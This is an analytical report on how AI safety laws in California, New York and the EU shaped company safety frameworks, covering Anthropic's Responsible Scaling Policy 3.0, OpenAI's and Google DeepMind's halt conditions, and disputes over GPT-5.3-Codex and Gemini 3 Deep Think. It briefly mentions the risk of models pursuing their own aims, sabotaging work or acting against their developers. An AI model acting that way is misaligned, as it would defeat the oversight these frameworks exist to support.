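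California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds, but the law does not set any, so a company may choose lenient ones as long as it follows them. New York's RAISE Act also requires companies to publish and follow a framework. WXXI News and Mondaq reported in 2026 that developers must register in New York from November of that year.

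| Law | Applies from | Who needs a framework | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | $1 million per violation |
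| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Only the European penalty is likely to worry a leading company. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly nearing $20 billion a year in early 2026, so a European fine of 3% would be nearly $600 million. Gallagher argues that California's $1 million penalty does little to deter companies of this size.

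SB 53 also leaves out smaller developers, however capable their models are. Zhipu's 2025 revenue of $105 million was far below the law's revenue threshold, so California did not require it to publish a framework in 2026. The EU law has no revenue threshold and covers foreign developers that offer their models in Europe.

### Who signed the EU code

The European Commission lists eight of the twenty Seoul signatories as having signed the whole code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter because it considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). The other eleven are not on the list. They include Meta, which rejected the code, and Zhipu.

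Mistral's signature is compatible with its failure to publish a safety framework. A company may sign the safety chapter even if it has no model with systemic risk and does not intend to develop one. If Mistral does have such a model, it could have given the AI Office a framework that the public has not seen. In either case, Mistral would not have kept its Seoul promise to publish a framework.

### Whether the documents answer to Seoul or to the law

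Companies published many frameworks around the Paris deadline, clearly in response to Seoul, but the law influenced the later versions more than Seoul did. xAI wrote its December 2025 framework to comply with SB 53. Its June 2026 version took its terms from the EU code, a month before the Commission could start enforcing the rules. Meta's 2026 rewrite covers any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, which is almost exactly California's threshold. The Future of Life Institute also links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to the approaching deadlines in the United States and Europe.

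The Seoul commitments may still have influenced legislation indirectly. Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and Europe. Legislators probably found it easier to require a kind of document that a dozen companies had already written than to invent a new one.

A law that makes companies follow their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. While xAI's December 2025 framework was in force, releasing another model above its limit on lying could have led to a fine. xAI removed the limit six months later. Avoiding a fine is a possible motive, but these facts don't show that it was xAI's reason.

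Anthropic used a different method to keep its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy outside the law's requirements. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law, and the Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. According to Gallagher, the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She suspects an auditor would find Anthropic in compliance because the framework was designed to be easy to satisfy.

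Anthropic says it wants the voluntary policy to focus on the worst risks, and that laws such as SB 53 define catastrophic risk differently. That is a fair reason to have two documents, but it does not explain why the legally binding one should have weaker safeguards, particularly as Anthropic had supported SB 53, arguing that it would make every company spell out how it handles risk.

### The White House accord

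The US federal government has not required companies to have frameworks. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws but did not propose any federal duty to publish or verify a framework.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All six companies had also signed the Seoul commitments. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit (2026), and said he would name someone to oversee it. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new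 "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo (2026).

An external auditor would be an advance on the Seoul text, which did not require one. However, an auditor can only compare a company's conduct with a standard, and will have little to check if that standard is a framework without measurable limits, such as xAI's from June 2026.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops that language.

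The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do. Stronger measures, such as security against theft by state-backed attackers, are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

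Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Version 3.0 defines these as models able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
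- **All its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if even one close competitor is careless, which is also when Anthropic expects the industry to be most dangerous.

Anthropic's old policy also had an exception for competitors, in a footnote, but Williams and Freund explain that the default has changed. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if a rival did not have equivalent ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them only if it has a clear lead or others do the same. Williams and Freund also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to carry out even the measures it promises to take on its own.

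Anthropic also removed a threshold from its policy when its models were getting close to it. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to show in writing how it had mitigated the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with the much higher one for highly capable models. Anthropic did still examine the danger, and published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

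Version 3.0 also added a duty for Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risks. The report must assess the overall risk and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. If the argument for proceeding depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. An outside review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

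Later revisions changed less. Since April, the Trust itself has been able to request an outside review. By version 3.4, in July, Anthropic had added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the two promises do not cover. It called this a clarification, since nothing in version 3.0 had prevented it from pausing. Version 3.4 also guarantees that at least 200 employees will see the full Risk Reports, down from all staff with regular clearance.

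### Anthropic's reasons

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave the fullest defence of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that he had pushed for the change for about a year and does not regard it as a sad necessity. He makes three main arguments.

Karnofsky's first argument is that a company should not slow down alone. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the matching security ready in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, made the same argument to TIME, saying it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported.

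The second argument is about evidence. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that its models posed a low risk of helping to make weapons. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects this "grey zone" to last a long time. A company that paused during it would struggle to convince others of the danger and might seem to be raising a false alarm.

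Third, he argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown, which created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted by Gallagher). Karnofsky does not think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he expected the pressure to grow.

The third argument is the most persuasive, because it applies to any company that evaluates its own work. xAI's decision to treat Grok Code Fast 1 as a special case looks like an example of the same pressure. But removing the consequence of crossing a threshold also removes much of the reason to have one. Karnofsky himself credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak, because many busy teams had to treat jailbreak resistance as a requirement.

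Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change but eventually supported it. They thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to have paused, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. Even so, they saw a drawback in losing the signal of a pause. They thought governments would notice if Anthropic stopped work because its model was too dangerous, but doubted that a report calling the risk unacceptable would have the same effect if the company released the model anyway.

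Critics were more concerned about trust. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replied that his writing had always allowed for escape clauses, and that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what. In the post itself, however, he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally. Mowshowitz adds in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments.

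None of these arguments reconciles version 3.0 with the Seoul text, which has no exception for careless competitors. Anthropic says it cannot make such a promise alone, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI made the same promise to halt in Seoul. If Anthropic had expected them to keep it, its argument about competitors would apply mainly to DeepSeek and other companies that never signed. Version 3.0 therefore implies that Anthropic, one of the most safety-focused signatories, did not think it could rely on the others' promises.

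### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI had added a competitor clause ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. When it announced version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase it. It would also have to announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make the clause much narrower than Google DeepMind's, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

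Version 2 also replaced OpenAI's simple rule about scores. OpenAI may now deploy a model with high capability once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with critical capability needs such safeguards during development as well. The framework no longer tracks persuasion. On the other hand, it measures how much more a model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon than the tools available in 2021 would, so a rival's dangerous chatbot cannot raise the baseline.

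OpenAI's leaders can still reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, although a board committee can reverse their decision. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove the leaders' power to override the group.

Google DeepMind had already weakened its halt condition before the Paris summit by changing "would" to "may". Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, added harmful manipulation and misalignment to the risks it covers, and it compares a model's contribution to weapons-making with what people could do without generative AI. Both changes strengthen the framework. But the institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of its executives, and in 2026 it still asked the company to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments".

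| Company | Halt condition before the change | Later wording | Role of competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Withdraw the model, and pause training of equal or stronger ones, if security or deployment safeguards fail | Delay highly capable models in two situations, and "strongly consider pausing" in others | Determines whether the promise to delay applies |
| OpenAI | No deployment above medium risk, no further development above high | Proceed once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | May justify weaker safeguards, under four conditions |
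| Google DeepMind | "Would" put work on hold or take other steps to ensure safeguards | Response plan "may" include a hold (version 2.0) | May affect whether it adopts the protocols at all |

All three companies have since expressed support for slowing down together. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But a joint pause would require several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on identical terms that others could verify, and no company offered to go first. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

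### Disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3 Deep Think

The Midas Project also accused OpenAI and Google of failing to follow their own frameworks. Gallagher describes both cases, which date from February 2026.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as high capability in cybersecurity, its first model to receive that rating. The Midas Project argued that, under OpenAI's safety framework, this rating required safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged later in the report that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

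OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to test. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler found no ambiguity in the text.

OpenAI may well be right about what it had intended, but a company without a robust test for autonomy cannot be confident that its model lacks the ability. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic would have treated such uncertainty as a reason to apply the safeguards. SB 53 was already in force, so if OpenAI was relying on the Preparedness Framework to comply with it, breaching the framework could also have broken the law.

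The Google case concerned Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning. An update on 12 February scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any.

A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's existing evaluations applied. Google later said that its further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, and that users had used a frontier model for seven days without being able to read its evaluation.

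The evidence against Google is weaker than the evidence against OpenAI. Puzzle scores are a poor guide to whether a model can help make weapons, and Google may have done all the testing its framework required. If so, it failed only to disclose that testing for a week. But its first answer relied on old tests and its second on new ones, and outsiders could not check either.

Both cases are less clear than xAI's, because OpenAI and Google could each dispute what their own rules meant.

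### Whether the others rose or the leaders fell

The case that the other companies caught up is based mostly on what their documents now cover. xAI's framework now applies its test of acceptable risk to development as well as deployment, and Meta's includes loss of control. Both changes are improvements, and the laws probably account for much of xAI's.

The leading companies, however, made most of the changes to commitments on halting. In February 2025 the frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI specified what would make them stop, and Meta, Microsoft and G42 had added their own halt conditions. By the summer of 2026 Anthropic's promise depended on its competitors, OpenAI could relax its promise because of competitors, and Meta had deleted the words "stop development". xAI had added a halt condition but dropped the figures needed to check it. Meta's change came six weeks after Anthropic's. Williams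 and Freund had warned that other companies might use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but there is no evidence that Meta did so.

The laws help explain why coverage improved while halt conditions weakened. California does not require companies to stop at any particular level of risk. The EU code comes closer because it requires measurable risk tiers and a test of whether risk is acceptable. xAI's public framework mentions tiers without defining them, so either the definitions are in a document that only the AI Office can see, or xAI has not met that part of the code.

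The leading companies are still ahead on reporting. Anthropic promises to publish its assessment of internal models that pose significant extra risks, while Meta promises only to send such reports to the authorities "as appropriate". In 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still graded the frameworks of all three leading companies above those of Meta and xAI. Zhipu and Mistral took no part in the convergence because they had no published frameworks.
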